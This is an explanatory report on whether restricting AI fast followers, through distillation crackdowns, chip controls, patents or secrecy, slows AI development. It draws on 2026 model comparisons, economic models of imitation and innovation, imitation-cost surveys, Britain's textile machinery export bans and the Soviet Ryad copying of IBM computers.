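# Whether restricting fast followers can slow AI development: evidence from technology imitation and diffusion

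## What fast followers are and how restricting them might matter

A fast follower is a firm or country that reproduces a leader's advance soon after it appears, usually at lower cost. At the start of September 2026, for example, the US company Anthropic released an AI model called Claude Fable 5.1, and 64 days later, on November 4, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found the two models level on a common index of test scores. Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $10 per million of output, which *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. The US government wants to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. CyberScoop reported that in September three federal agencies accused Moonshot and others of doing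 this on an industrial scale.

Inventing something usually costs more than copying it, so firms and governments have often tried to restrict copiers. A restriction that works will slow the copier, but its effect on the leader and on the technology as a whole is much harder to predict.

### The basic terms

The frontier is the best capability anyone has reached at a given time. In AI, outsiders see only part of it, because a company may have a stronger model it has not released. Raschka therefore compares publicly available models, and warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

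A follower's lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. It changes over time. The lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 64 days when Moonshot published it to 93 days by December 3, because the model stayed the same for those 29 days. The lag also depends on the date used to measure it. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, and measuring from that date instead of the publication date would make the initial lag 12 days shorter.

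Different tests give different lags too. Raschka put the earlier Kimi K3 at 95 days behind when it came out. A joint US-UK government assessment put the same model closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind. All of these estimates can be right, so a claim that some policy has lengthened "the lag" means little unless it specifies which lag.

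Lead time is the period in which an innovator has its product to itself. It ends when the first copy appears, though a follower's lag can keep growing after that. During its lead time, an innovator can charge more than it could with a rival in the market. Lead time is therefore one source of appropriability (how much of an innovation's value its inventor can keep), along with patents and secrecy.

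A spillover is knowledge that benefits others without payment to those who produced it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes several ways knowledge spills over between AI companies. Researchers gossip, change jobs, and reconstruct rivals' methods from public information. Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough to make other labs start working on it. Spillovers also run from followers to leaders, who read the followers' papers and hire their staff.

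Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower never sees the stronger model's code or internal parameters, which is why LawAI, a legal research institute, considers "theft" an inaccurate word for it. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic acknowledges in a passage quoted in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. Anthropic complains that competitors can use the same technique to acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost.

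An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run. Kimi K3.1 Pro is open-weight and Claude Fable 5.1 is not. "Open-weight," "Chinese" and "follower" are separate properties, though people often conflate them. For example, Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open-weight model on December 3, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, much further behind than Moonshot's model.

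### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

"Slowing AI down" can mean slowing the followers, the frontier, or innovation overall. A restriction can affect one of these without changing the others, or slow one while speeding up another.

Suppose a leader gains 10 points a month on some test and a follower trails it by three months, or 30 points. A restriction then lengthens the lag to six months, or 60 points. The follower advances more slowly while the lag is growing. Once the lag settles at six months, the follower gains 10 points a month again, because a constant lag means equal speed. The restriction has delayed the follower by three months and has not slowed the frontier. The follower would remain slower than the leader only if its lag kept growing indefinitely.

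Now suppose the leader feels safer and slows to 5 points a month. With a lag of six months, the gap eventually returns to 30 points, even though both sides are now moving at half their old speed. Lags and gaps only measure how far the follower is behind the leader, so finding out whether the frontier has slowed requires measuring the leader's progress separately.

Total innovation is broader than either. It includes new work by leaders and followers, as well as follow-on innovation, which is new work by anyone that builds on an earlier invention. Much follow-on innovation, such as a cheaper way to make an existing product or a new use for it, doesn't advance the frontier. A restriction could lead the leader to invest more and several followers to give up, so the frontier might advance faster while total innovation falls.

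Slowing the leader can also slow its followers. A newsletter essay by mtslive in *America First* suggests that if US companies coordinated to slow their own frontier, open models elsewhere would probably slow too, since their developers draw on American advances. The essay adds that companies could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing internal progress as much. Its author calls this speculation. Such a gap would be hard to detect, because slower releases look the same from outside whether or not internal progress has slowed.

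### Kinds of restriction

Epoch AI lists three ways for a lab with little compute (the computing capacity used to develop and run AI models) to keep up with labs that have more. It can invent better methods, replicate the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Restrictions differ in which of these they block.

Without needing anyone's permission, an innovator can use secrecy to block replication, but secrecy weakens whenever an employee leaves or a buyer takes the product apart.

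Patents and other exclusive rights work in nearly the opposite way. The inventor discloses the invention, and the law forbids others from using it without permission. Because the inventor can sell that permission, a patent may turn a follower into a paying licensee without slowing it much.

Some restrictions deny a follower the skilled workers, equipment or materials it needs, even if it already knows what to do. In AI the scarce input is advanced chips, which all three ways of keeping up require. Governments can also restrict remote use of machines. One example is the US rule of November 19, 2026 on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers, described in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

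Limits on access to a product matter most when followers can learn from the product itself, as they do in distillation. A company can block suspicious accounts, sell only to selected customers, or keep its best model to itself, but each of these measures has drawbacks for the company. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse of a model and giving customers easy access to it.

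Access to leading companies' models could matter more if AI models come to do most of the work of building their successors. In a short online post, Parker Whitfill imagines OpenAI using GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A fast follower with access to GPT-8 could then use it to train GPT-9 and take the lead without paying to train the earlier models. A commenter replied that leading companies would more likely use their best models internally and release less capable ones.

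### Routes from a restriction to the frontier

Restricting followers affects the frontier indirectly, by changing the leader's incentives and resources and the supply of new ideas. This can happen in six main ways.

| Route | How it works | Effect on the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Higher returns | Copies arrive later, so the leader earns more from each advance and has more reason to make the next one. | Faster |
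| Less pressure | With no close rival, the leader loses less by taking its time. | Slower |
| Lost ideas | Followers who cannot build on the leader's work contribute fewer improvements of their own. | Slower |
| Forced invention | Followers who cannot copy have to find their own methods, and some of these may be better. | Faster |
| Smaller market | The leader loses sales to the followers and has less to gain from new products. | Slower |
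| Room to slow down | A leader with a longer lead can choose to develop its next advance more cautiously. | Slower, if the leader so chooses |

The usual argument for protecting leaders is that imitation reduces their returns. An article in Just Security, for example, argues that Chinese labs erode the economic basis of American leadership when they extract capabilities without paying to produce them. *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights* (Jovanovic and Wang, 2025) formalizes the general idea with a model in which some firms pay to invent a product and others then learn it from them for free. If *k* of *N* possible firms already make the product, the number of producers grows at the rate γ*k*(*N* − *k*), where γ measures how easily the idea spreads. With 100 possible producers, growth is slow when 10 have the idea (γ times 900), fastest at 50 (γ times 2,500), and slow again at 90. Each new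 producer lowers the price, so inventors earn the most early on.

A smaller γ, meaning slower copying, therefore draws more firms into inventing. A bigger market does the same, so a restriction that also takes customers from the leader can undo part of its own benefit. Jovanovic and Wang nonetheless conclude that deliberately slowing diffusion makes society worse off, because output grows later. Their model covers a single invention, so it shows how many firms will pay to invent something but not how quickly one invention follows another.

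*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models a series of advances. Two firms share each industry, and a firm that has fallen behind must catch up before it can take the lead. Firms do research for the extra profit from the next step, and a firm can be very profitable while having little to gain from another one. In the limiting case, customers see no difference between the two products, so firms that are level compete their profits down to zero. If each step halves a firm's costs, a firm one step ahead keeps 50% of the industry's sales as profit, a firm two steps ahead 75%, and a firm three steps ahead 87.5%. The first step is therefore worth 50 percentage points, the second 25 and the third 12.5, so a firm far ahead of its rival has much less reason to hurry than one that is level with its rival.

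In this model, easier imitation shortens the time for which a leader collects its profit and brings firms level more often. Aghion and colleagues find that a little imitation almost always raises growth, except where competition is already close to the limiting case just described. A lot of imitation always lowers growth, which falls toward zero as copying becomes perfectly easy. The same restriction might therefore speed up growth in an industry where copying is rampant and slow it where copying is already difficult.

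The pressure on a leader also depends on who its nearest rival is. Willison noted that in October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the same score to Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Restricting Moonshot would leave those rivals in place.

*Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* (Bessen and Maskin, 2009) makes the argument about lost ideas. It considers industries in which each invention builds on the one before and different firms try different lines of research. Suppose one firm has a 40% chance of making the next advance. Adding a second, independent firm with the same chance raises the probability that at least one succeeds to 64%. If the second firm repeated the first one's approach, the probability would stay at 40%. Shutting out a follower therefore lowers the chance of an advance to the extent that the follower would have tried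 something different. The inventor might also profit from being copied, since later advances can raise its future income. Bessen and Maskin assume that copying takes some time or investment, because instant free copying would leave the inventor with no revenue.

Defenders of patents reply that an owner can always license a follower with good ideas. Bessen and Maskin answer that the owner often knows less than the follower about what the follower could earn, and so may set a fee too high for the follower to accept. An outright ban would prevent the two from negotiating a license at all.

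Restricting fast followers could instead speed up AI development by forcing them to invent new methods. Epoch AI reasons that a lab short of compute has more incentive to try risky, unusual methods that save compute, while a leader with far larger training runs loses more when such a method fails. But it doubts that labs with little compute will out-invent those with a lot, because experiments also need compute. A follower may also spend years rediscovering what the leader already knows, which raises its costs without advancing the frontier. Forced invention speeds up the frontier only if the follower's new method carries it past the leader, or if the leader learns of the method and adopts it.

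Restricting fast followers could slow frontier AI development if the leading companies chose to use their longer lead that way. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has proposed extending the American lead to gain time for managing the risks of automated AI research, according to *Import AI 468*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026). Company heads say they cannot slow down for fear that China will catch up, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). If that fear is what keeps them from slowing down, holding followers back could permit pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible. If the companies are mainly racing one another, or want the revenue from the next model, they could just as well use a longer lead to get further ahead.

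## What economists have found about the cost and effects of imitation

The effect a restriction on followers can have depends on how easily they could copy without it. Economists have studied this mostly by asking companies what it costs to reproduce a rival's product, how long it takes and what makes it difficult. The main surveys date from the 1980s and 1990s and cover American manufacturing. Theories of how copying affects innovation are older, and they differ on whether restricting copying speeds up or slows innovation.

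### What it costs to copy

In 1981 the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first study to measure the cost of copying. It covered 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they counted everything a copier must spend to reach the market: applied research, product specification, a prototype or pilot plant, factories and equipment, and the start of manufacturing and marketing. They looked only at legal copying, and if the product had a patent, they included the cost of inventing a way around it.

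The imitation cost ratio, which is the copier's cost divided by the innovator's, averaged about 0.65, so a product that cost $10 million to develop and launch would typically cost about $6.5 million to copy. Copiers also needed about 70% as much time as innovators to get from the start of applied research to the first sale.

Cost ratios for individual products varied widely around these averages. About half the products had a ratio below 0.40 or above 0.90, and for about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. Mansfield found that in many of these cases the innovator had better know-how, meaning detailed technical experience that patents don't reveal and rivals cannot quickly acquire. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, adds that the ratio depended partly on how much of the original cost had gone into research. A copier can skip some research by seeing what worked,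 but it still needs a factory and customers. The average of 0.65 is therefore a poor guide to products that need no factory.

The data have some weaknesses. Rivals had already copied 34 of the 48 products, but for the other 14 the researchers relied on the innovator's own estimate of what copying would cost. The sample also included only products that firms had decided to launch, so it left out any project that a firm abandoned for fear of being copied.

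A larger survey found that important inventions are harder to copy than ordinary ones. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business what it typically costs to duplicate a competitor's innovation, as a share of the competitor's research and development spending. For a typical unpatented product, the median answer was half or less in 67 of the 127 lines of business with usable answers. For a major patented product, it was half or less in only 5. In 105, it was more than three quarters, or managers thought that nobody could copy the product in time to matter.

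Respondents most often said that only three to five firms could copy a major innovation. A restriction aimed at a few capable followers could therefore cover most of the likely copiers, even in an industry with many firms.

### How quickly copies arrive, and what patents change

Information about new products spreads fast. In a 1985 study that Levin and colleagues cite, Mansfield surveyed ten industries. In nine of them, the median firm said rivals usually learned what a new product was and how it worked within six to twelve months.

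In two thirds of the lines of business that Levin and colleagues surveyed, managers expected a competitive copy of a typical unpatented product within a year. For a major patented product, the most common answer was one to three years, and the next most common was three to five.

Patents slow copiers less than their legal force suggests. In the study of 48 products, rivals had copied about 60% of the successful patented ones within four years. Rivals can often achieve the same result in ways the patent does not cover. Mansfield reports that patents raised the cost of copying by a median of 11%, with increases of about 30% for drugs, 10% for chemicals, and 7% for electronics and machinery. Levin and colleagues found somewhat larger effects of 40 percentage points for drugs, 25 to 30 for chemicals, and 7 to 15 for electronics.

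Patents mattered far more for a few products than the median suggests. Mansfield gives estimates for 33 products. For 23 of them, a patent added, or would have added, less than 20% to the cost of copying, but for 6 it at least doubled the cost. Firms believed that patents had delayed the first copy by less than a few months for about half of the patented innovations, but by four years or more for about 15%.

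Patents can even help a copier, because the inventor has to publish how the invention works. For two of the unpatented products in the study, a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster.

Mansfield and his co-authors also asked firms which of their patented innovations they would have introduced without patent protection. The firms said they would not have introduced about half. Most of those were drugs, and excluding drugs, the share was below a quarter. The question was hypothetical, and firms that benefit from patents have a reason to exaggerate their need for them. Even so, a later survey of 100 firms found four industries (office equipment, motor vehicles, rubber and textiles) in which no firm considered patents essential to any invention it had made between 1981 and 1983.

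### Why most industries rely on lead time and secrecy

If patents are often weak, innovators must be protecting their profits in some other way. Levin and colleagues asked managers to rate several methods on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). In the table, "learning curve" refers to a firm's costs falling as it gains experience in production.

| Method of protection | New products | New production processes |
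|---|---|---|
| Sales and service | 5.59 | 4.55 |
| Lead time | 5.41 | 5.11 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.09 | 5.02 |
| Patents to prevent copying | 4.33 | 3.52 |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 |

Secrecy works better for processes than for products because a firm can keep a process inside its factory, while anyone can buy a product and take it apart. Patents work best in chemicals because it is much easier to show that two molecules are identical than to show that parts of two complicated machines do the same job in the same way.

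Levin and colleagues point out that an innovator gets some lead time without any effort to protect the invention. They also found almost no relationship between how hard copying was in an industry and how highly its managers rated lead time. An innovator can apparently profit from being first even where copying is quick and cheap, perhaps because it uses its lead to win customers and cut its costs.

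Secrecy seems to have become more important over the following decade. For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed 1,478 industrial research labs in 1994. Managers said that secrecy and lead time had each effectively protected just over half of their product innovations, more than any other method. Patents came last. Both surveys covered large firms in 33 industries. These firms ranked secrecy first or second for protecting products in none of the industries in 1983, but in 24 of them in 1994. Cohen and colleagues could not explain the change, although managers had also become more worried about how much a patent reveals.

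According to Cohen and colleagues, firms kept applying for patents anyway, partly to stop rivals from patenting related inventions, to bargain with other patent owners and to avoid lawsuits. The number of patents in an industry is therefore a poor measure of how well its firms can prevent copying.

Managers in the 1987 survey also rated ways of learning about a rival's technology. For new products, they rated doing their own R&D highest (5.00 out of 7), followed by taking the product apart (4.83), buying a license (4.62) and hiring the rival's researchers (4.08). One manager explained that studying a competitor's invention can also help a firm's research in other areas. Similarly, Mansfield reports that countries that spend more on R&D in an industry tend to start making new products sooner, even when the products were invented elsewhere.

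A restriction that blocks one way of learning therefore leaves followers with several others. It will probably have the least effect on those with strong research teams of their own.

### What a longer lead does to the leader

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow made the classic argument for protecting inventors. As Mansfield summarizes it, a firm has little or no reason to develop something that others can copy for much less than the firm spent, because competition from the copies would push the price down before the firm recovered its costs. If Arrow is right, restricting followers will produce more inventions, but only where fear of copying would otherwise have stopped an inventor from going ahead.

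Mansfield's evidence suggests that many projects are profitable despite copying. He and his colleagues estimated the yearly return on the money invested in each of 17 industrial innovations. The median return was 56% for society as a whole and 25% for the innovator, so much of the benefit went to other people. Here too, the sample contained only innovations that firms had gone ahead with.

An example with invented numbers shows how lead time affects profit. Suppose a firm spends $120 million to develop a product that will sell for 24 months before it becomes obsolete. The firm earns $10 million a month while it is the only seller and $2 million a month once copies arrive. If the copies arrive after 6 months, it earns 6 × 10 + 18 × 2 = $96 million and loses $24 million. If a restriction delays the copies to 12 months, it earns 12 × 10 + 12 × 2 = $144 million and makes a profit of $24 million.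 The project breaks even with a lead of nine months.

Now suppose the product is already on the market and the firm could launch a new version for another $45 million. Customers would switch to the new version, and the firm would again earn $10 million a month until rivals copied it.

With a 6-month lead, the firm should launch the new version at the end of month 6. The old product would earn only $2 million a month from then on, so the new version adds $8 million a month for six months. That comes to $48 million, slightly more than the new version costs.

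With a 12-month lead, the old product is still earning $10 million a month at that point. A new version would take sales from it and add nothing until month 13, so the firm does better to wait until the end of month 12. The longer lead cuts its pace from one new version every 6 months to one every 12.

The result changes if the new version costs $60 million. With a 6-month lead, it would bring in only $48 million, so the firm never builds it. With a 12-month lead, it would bring in $96 million, and the firm launches it at the end of month 12. A longer lead can delay advances that would have been profitable with a shorter one, while making more expensive advances worthwhile. Which effect is larger depends on how much the next advance costs compared with the profits from being first.

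The example also assumes that copiers are the only threat. If another company could launch a better product after six months, the firm would lose its $10 million a month no matter how long the copiers took, and it would have to hurry as before.

Levin and colleagues found that industries with better protection against imitation had faster innovation, as judged by managers, but not higher R&D spending. They suggest that strong protection may discourage research aimed at copying more than it encourages research aimed at inventing. If so, restricting followers could reduce total research while increasing the number of new products. This is only a correlation, however, and industries with strong protection may differ in other ways.

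### Close rivals and the inverted U

In the model by Aghion and colleagues described in the previous section, firms have the most reason to hurry when their technology is equally advanced. As copying gets easier, innovation rises and then falls, a pattern economists call an inverted U. A restriction on copying can therefore speed innovation up if copying is already easy enough to put the industry past the peak, or slow it down if the industry is below the peak. Predicting the effect requires knowing which side of the peak an industry is on, and that cannot be determined from the model alone.

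Economists have found a similar curve in data on industry concentration, the share of sales that goes to the few largest firms. In a test described by Levin and colleagues, American industries with moderate concentration spent the largest share of sales on R&D, and those with very high or very low concentration spent less. The rate of innovation followed the same pattern.

The curve largely disappeared when the researchers also accounted for how well firms in each industry could protect their inventions and how many technological opportunities they had. The estimated effect of concentration on R&D shrank about tenfold and was no longer statistically significant. Industries with moderate concentration may have done more R&D because they had more to discover.

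This is weak evidence against the theory, because the theory is about the technology gap between rivals and concentration does not measure that gap. Two firms can have equal market shares even when one has far better technology. A better test would follow the same leader as its rivals caught up or fell behind.

### When each invention builds on the last

Bessen and Maskin, who argue that a follower with different ideas raises the chance of the next advance, also work out when a leader would gain from being copied. The leader never gains if the invention is a one-off, because the copier takes some of the profit and gives nothing back. It can gain when there is a series of inventions, because it can later build on what the copier discovers.

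In an early version of their paper, from 2000, Bessen and Maskin use a simple form of the model in which each advance makes the next one possible, and the series ends if nobody succeeds. As an invented example, suppose each advance is worth $100 million, and each attempt costs a firm $10 million and has a 50% chance of success. A firm working alone would, on average, make two attempts and achieve one advance before the series ends, so its expected profit is $100 million − $20 million = $80 million.

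If the firm has a rival that copies every advance and also does independent research, the chance that at least one of them succeeds rises to 75%, and the expected number of advances rises from one to three. Each firm can expect to pay for four attempts, or $40 million.

If competition leaves each firm with 45% of the value of every advance, each expects to make $135 million − $40 million = $95 million, which is more than the original firm expected to make alone. If fiercer price competition leaves each firm with only 30%, each expects $90 million − $40 million = $50 million. The original firm would then prefer to shut its rival out, even though society would lose two of the three expected advances. A leader's support for a restriction is therefore no evidence that it would speed up innovation.

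The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that one failure ends the series. If firms could try again, a second firm would usually contribute less, because it would save time but would not be needed to keep the line of research going.

In the version published in 2009, Bessen and Maskin distinguish the first invention in a series from later ones. The prospect of a patent encourages firms to compete for the first invention. After that, the winner may demand license fees that some followers cannot afford, which holds back later inventions. On average, society does better without patents if research is usually cheap for followers and valuable inventions are common enough. By the same reasoning, restricting followers would do more harm in a technology that is already advancing step by step than in one that nobody has yet gotten to work.

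Bessen and Maskin offer several kinds of evidence, including the history of 23 major new products, from the transistor to the zipper. They found that improvements came fastest while many new firms were entering the market and shortly afterwards. If protection from competitors were the main spur to innovation, improvements should have come fastest while one firm had the market to itself. The effect of entry was small, at roughly one extra innovation for every 30 or 40 new firms. A promising technology could also attract new firms and produce many innovations without one causing the other. Bessen and Maskin tried to correct for this statistically, and the relationship remained.

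Some economists also point to software, for which American courts greatly strengthened patent protection in the 1980s and 1990s. The firms that acquired the most software patents then reduced their R&D spending relative to sales. If fear of being copied had been holding inventors back, stronger protection should have led to more research. Most of these firms made computer and electronics hardware, so changes in the hardware business may explain part of the decline.

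### Slowing the spread of an idea on purpose

Jovanovic and Wang concluded that deliberately slowing the spread of an idea makes society worse off. They checked this by fitting their model to the early years of 18 American industries, and the conclusion held in all 18.

Cars are one of the two industries they examine in detail. The number of American carmakers grew from 3 in 1895 to more than 200 by 1910. They estimate that the idea of making cars spread about one and a half times as fast in Michigan as in the rest of the country. They attribute this to the state's hostility to non-compete agreements, contracts that stop employees from leaving to join or start a rival. Michigan banned such agreements in 1905, ten years into the period, so the ban can explain only part of the difference. They also mention an older legal culture in the state that favored workers.

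They then calculate what would have happened if ideas had spread everywhere at Michigan's speed. Fewer firms would have paid to invent because copies would have arrived sooner, and the model's estimate of the initial number of innovators falls from 3.2 to 1.9. The benefit to society would still have been 3.1% higher, and their formula implies that the industry would have had more producers after about four years. A restriction on copying therefore attracts more inventors at the start but leaves a smaller industry for years afterwards.

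Free copying is not ideal in this model either, because inventors receive nothing for the knowledge they pass on, so too few firms invent. Jovanovic and Wang find that a modest license fee would solve this better than delay. Unlike a restriction, a fee rewards inventors without slowing the spread of the idea. In the car industry, the best fee would have been about 7% of the value of each copier's business, paid to the original inventor. It would have raised the share of potential producers that chose to invent from 1.5% to 15% and increased the benefit to society by 12.6%. For personal computers, the best fee was slightly under 6%.

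Restricting copying can also discourage invention when copiers pay inventors fees. If copiers pay a large enough share of their earnings, and lower prices attract enough buyers to raise the industry's total revenue, inventors earn more when copying is faster. A restriction is most likely to encourage invention where copiers pay nothing.

These calculations measure the value of the product to consumers minus the cost of inventing it. They leave out any harm the product might do, so they cannot show whether the safety benefits of a delay would justify it.

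## Embargoes on machines: British textile machinery and Soviet computers

Governments have sometimes banned exports of machines to try to hold back foreign copiers. Britain restricted textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, and the United States and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Each embargo lasted for decades, but the followers still obtained much of the technology. It is harder to say how many years the embargoes delayed them, or whether the leading countries innovated faster or slower as a result.

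### What Britain banned

In 1696 Parliament banned the export of machines for knitting silk stockings. William Gladstone told the House of Commons in 1843 that the lawmakers of 1696 had thought of machine making as a secret Britain could keep (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates).

A British law of 1719 dealt mainly with skilled workers, whom foreign governments were trying to recruit. John Holker, one of the best-known recruiters, was born near Manchester and worked for the French government for several decades. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how he collected English tools and samples and enticed experienced workers to France. France kept obtaining both workers and machines despite the law, according to *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of the rivalry between Britain and France.

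Four laws from 1774 to 1786 extended the ban to machines for making cotton, iron and steel goods. A notice in The Gazette, the government's newspaper, lists parts, models and plans among the forbidden items. A ship's captain who knowingly carried forbidden tools faced a £100 fine. A naval captain also lost his post, as did a customs officer who let the tools through.

### How spinning spread anyway

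Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton-spinning mill at Cromford, in the English Midlands, in 1771. The German merchant Johann Gottfried Brügelmann opened a similar mill near Düsseldorf in about 1784 and named the place Cromford.

The United States took longer. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed under Arkwright's partner Jedediah Strutt, left England in 1789 without any drawings. Merchants in Rhode Island already owned some spinning machines but could not get them to work properly. Slater built new ones from memory, and the mill began spinning in December 1790. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* points out that foreigners who bought a machine or learned its design often still needed an experienced engineer, as the Rhode Island merchants did.

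Some emigrants founded machine-making industries. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, began building wool-spinning machines at Verviers, in what is now Belgium, in 1799. His son John opened a works near Liège in 1817 that grew into one of the largest engineering firms in Europe.

The first German and American mills of Arkwright's type opened about 13 and 19 years after his own. These gaps are upper limits on the delay the bans caused, because foreigners would have needed time to hear of the machines, find mechanics and raise money anyway. Americans were also at war with Britain for much of the period. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, which covers the Philadelphia region from 1770 to 1820, attributes the timing there to market forces, technical constraints, and efforts to encourage or discourage the transfer.

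*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses government records to study the bans. It concludes that they became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite officials' great ingenuity. A blog summary of the article, *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, adds that smugglers could buy insurance against discovery, that the most important know-how gradually moved from individual workers into the machines, and that British policy was slow to adjust.

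Nobody can observe the same decades without the bans, so the share of the 13 or 19 years that they caused is unknown.

### Why Parliament gave the bans up

In 1824 Parliament lifted the ban on artisans emigrating, after a committee condemned it. The committee wanted more time to consider machinery exports, according to Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*. Parliament kept many of the restrictions on those exports until 1843, while the government licensed a growing number of exceptions.

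Under British law, a mechanic could now move to Belgium and build a spinning machine there, but he could not ship the same machine from Manchester without a license. According to Hansard, a speaker complained in December 1826 that the law encouraged the country's most useful machinists to emigrate.

Enforcement was also poor. Hansard for February 1825 reports that customs officers had testified that they could hardly tell forbidden machines from permitted ones. Exporters shipped machines in parts, and the parts that officers seized were worthless on their own, so the owners could buy them back for a nominal sum. In 1843 Joseph Brotherton, a member of Parliament, put the past year's legal exports at £500,000 and guessed that smugglers had taken out twice as much.

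Gladstone, who was responsible for the policy as president of the Board of Trade, argued that the ban now achieved almost nothing. He said that before other countries made their own machines, foreign manufacturers had paid about 50% above the British price for smuggled machinery. By 1843 they could buy from makers in Belgium and elsewhere at 20% to 30% above the British price.

His calculation can be restated for a machine that cost £100 in England and £120 to £130 from a foreign maker. If exports became legal, a foreign buyer would pay £100 for the English machine, £10 for carriage and £10 to £15 in import duty, or £120 to £125. That would save £5 to £10 compared with a £130 foreign machine, and nothing compared with a £120 one. Because machinery made up at most 5% of the value of the finished goods, the £5 to £10 saving would lower a foreign manufacturer's costs by only a quarter to half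 a percent.

This calculation applies to 1843, when foreign machine makers were well established. It is weak evidence about the 1780s, when hardly anyone outside Britain could build a good spinning machine at any price. The ban may have mattered most at first and lost its effect as foreign workshops learned to build the machines.

By 1843 British machine makers were losing orders to foreign workshops. Belgium exported £69,000 worth of machinery in 1834 and averaged £146,000 a year in the five years before the House of Commons debated the ban that year. Gladstone told the House about an Italian buyer who wanted English machines but had just ordered from Belgium because of the ban. A group of English machine makers said that workshops in Zurich had stopped making cotton machinery once Britain began to license its export. Belgian makers complained that English imports were displacing them at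 home. The witnesses had money at stake, but those on both sides agreed that the ban had sheltered Britain's foreign competitors. Grace's Guide notes that many British industrialists had objected to the policy for this reason.

Some manufacturers still wanted the ban. In 1825 the people of Nottingham petitioned Parliament to preserve the "immense advantages" of having the machines to themselves, according to Hansard. In 1843 Charles Hindley, who represented a spinning town, argued that the government could enforce the law by requiring makers to register every machine. He also objected that Gladstone had not shown how much competition repeal would bring. Gladstone's figures covered the price of machines, but not any benefit to foreign mills of getting the newest designs sooner. Parliament repealed the ban that year.

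The two men also disagreed about the effect on British invention. Gladstone warned that inventors would move to countries where they could sell freely. Hindley pointed out that mill owners invented many improvements too, and that machine makers would now sell these to the mill owners' foreign competitors.

Neither study measured the pace of invention. British inventors produced the spinning mule, the power loom and the self-acting mule while the bans were in force, but there is no similar period without bans to compare with this one. British mills also competed with one another throughout, so they had reason to improve their machines whether or not foreigners could copy them.

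### The Soviet decision to copy IBM

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. According to *Export Controls* (Elwell, 2000), American controls at first aimed to block nearly all exports to the Soviet Union and later concentrated on advanced technology with military uses. CoCom included most of the countries that could have sold the Soviet Union a substitute, an advantage that Britain had lacked by the 1830s.

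In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. It cost an estimated $5 billion to develop, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), a declassified report. Soviet factories were then making many types of computer that could not run each other's programs.

A Soviet commission recommended adopting the IBM System/360's architecture in January 1967, mainly to gain access to its software, and the government approved the program that December. These dates come from the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by Victor Przhijalkovskiy, who became the program's chief designer in 1977. The decision may have come earlier, since Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior Soviet official leaked it in about 1964.

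Five East European countries joined the project, which became known as Ryad ("row"). In 1969 one of its leaders proposed following British and West German computers instead, because those manufacturers were willing to help. His opponents, who won the dispute, answered that IBM had better software and that they could obtain it even under the embargo.

Ryad's designers copied the way IBM's machines organized data and instructions so that Ryad computers could run the same programs. The designers could not copy IBM's circuits directly because they used different components. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) found that no Ryad model exactly matched any IBM model.

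Copying was expensive. In 1967 the head of the Soviet commission, Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, estimated the cost at 10 billion rubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate. This implies an imitation cost ratio of about 2.8, compared with an average of 0.65 in Mansfield's study of American firms. The ratio is very rough because the official rate was a poor guide to real costs. But the Soviet Union also had to develop integrated circuits, circuit boards and magnetic disks, which an American firm copying a competitor could have bought.

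### How far behind the copies were

The Soviet bloc copied two generations of IBM computers, with similar lags.

| IBM family | First IBM machines | Main copies completed | Lag at completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| System/360 | 1965 | 1971–73 | 6–8 years |
| System/370 | 1970–71 | 1977–78 | 6–8 years |

Customers waited longer than these dates suggest. The CIA inferred from Soviet statements that planners hoped to build 3,000 to 5,000 Ryads a year by 1975. According to the final part of Przhijalkovskiy's history, Soviet and Bulgarian factories had built only 1,025 in total by the end of 1975.

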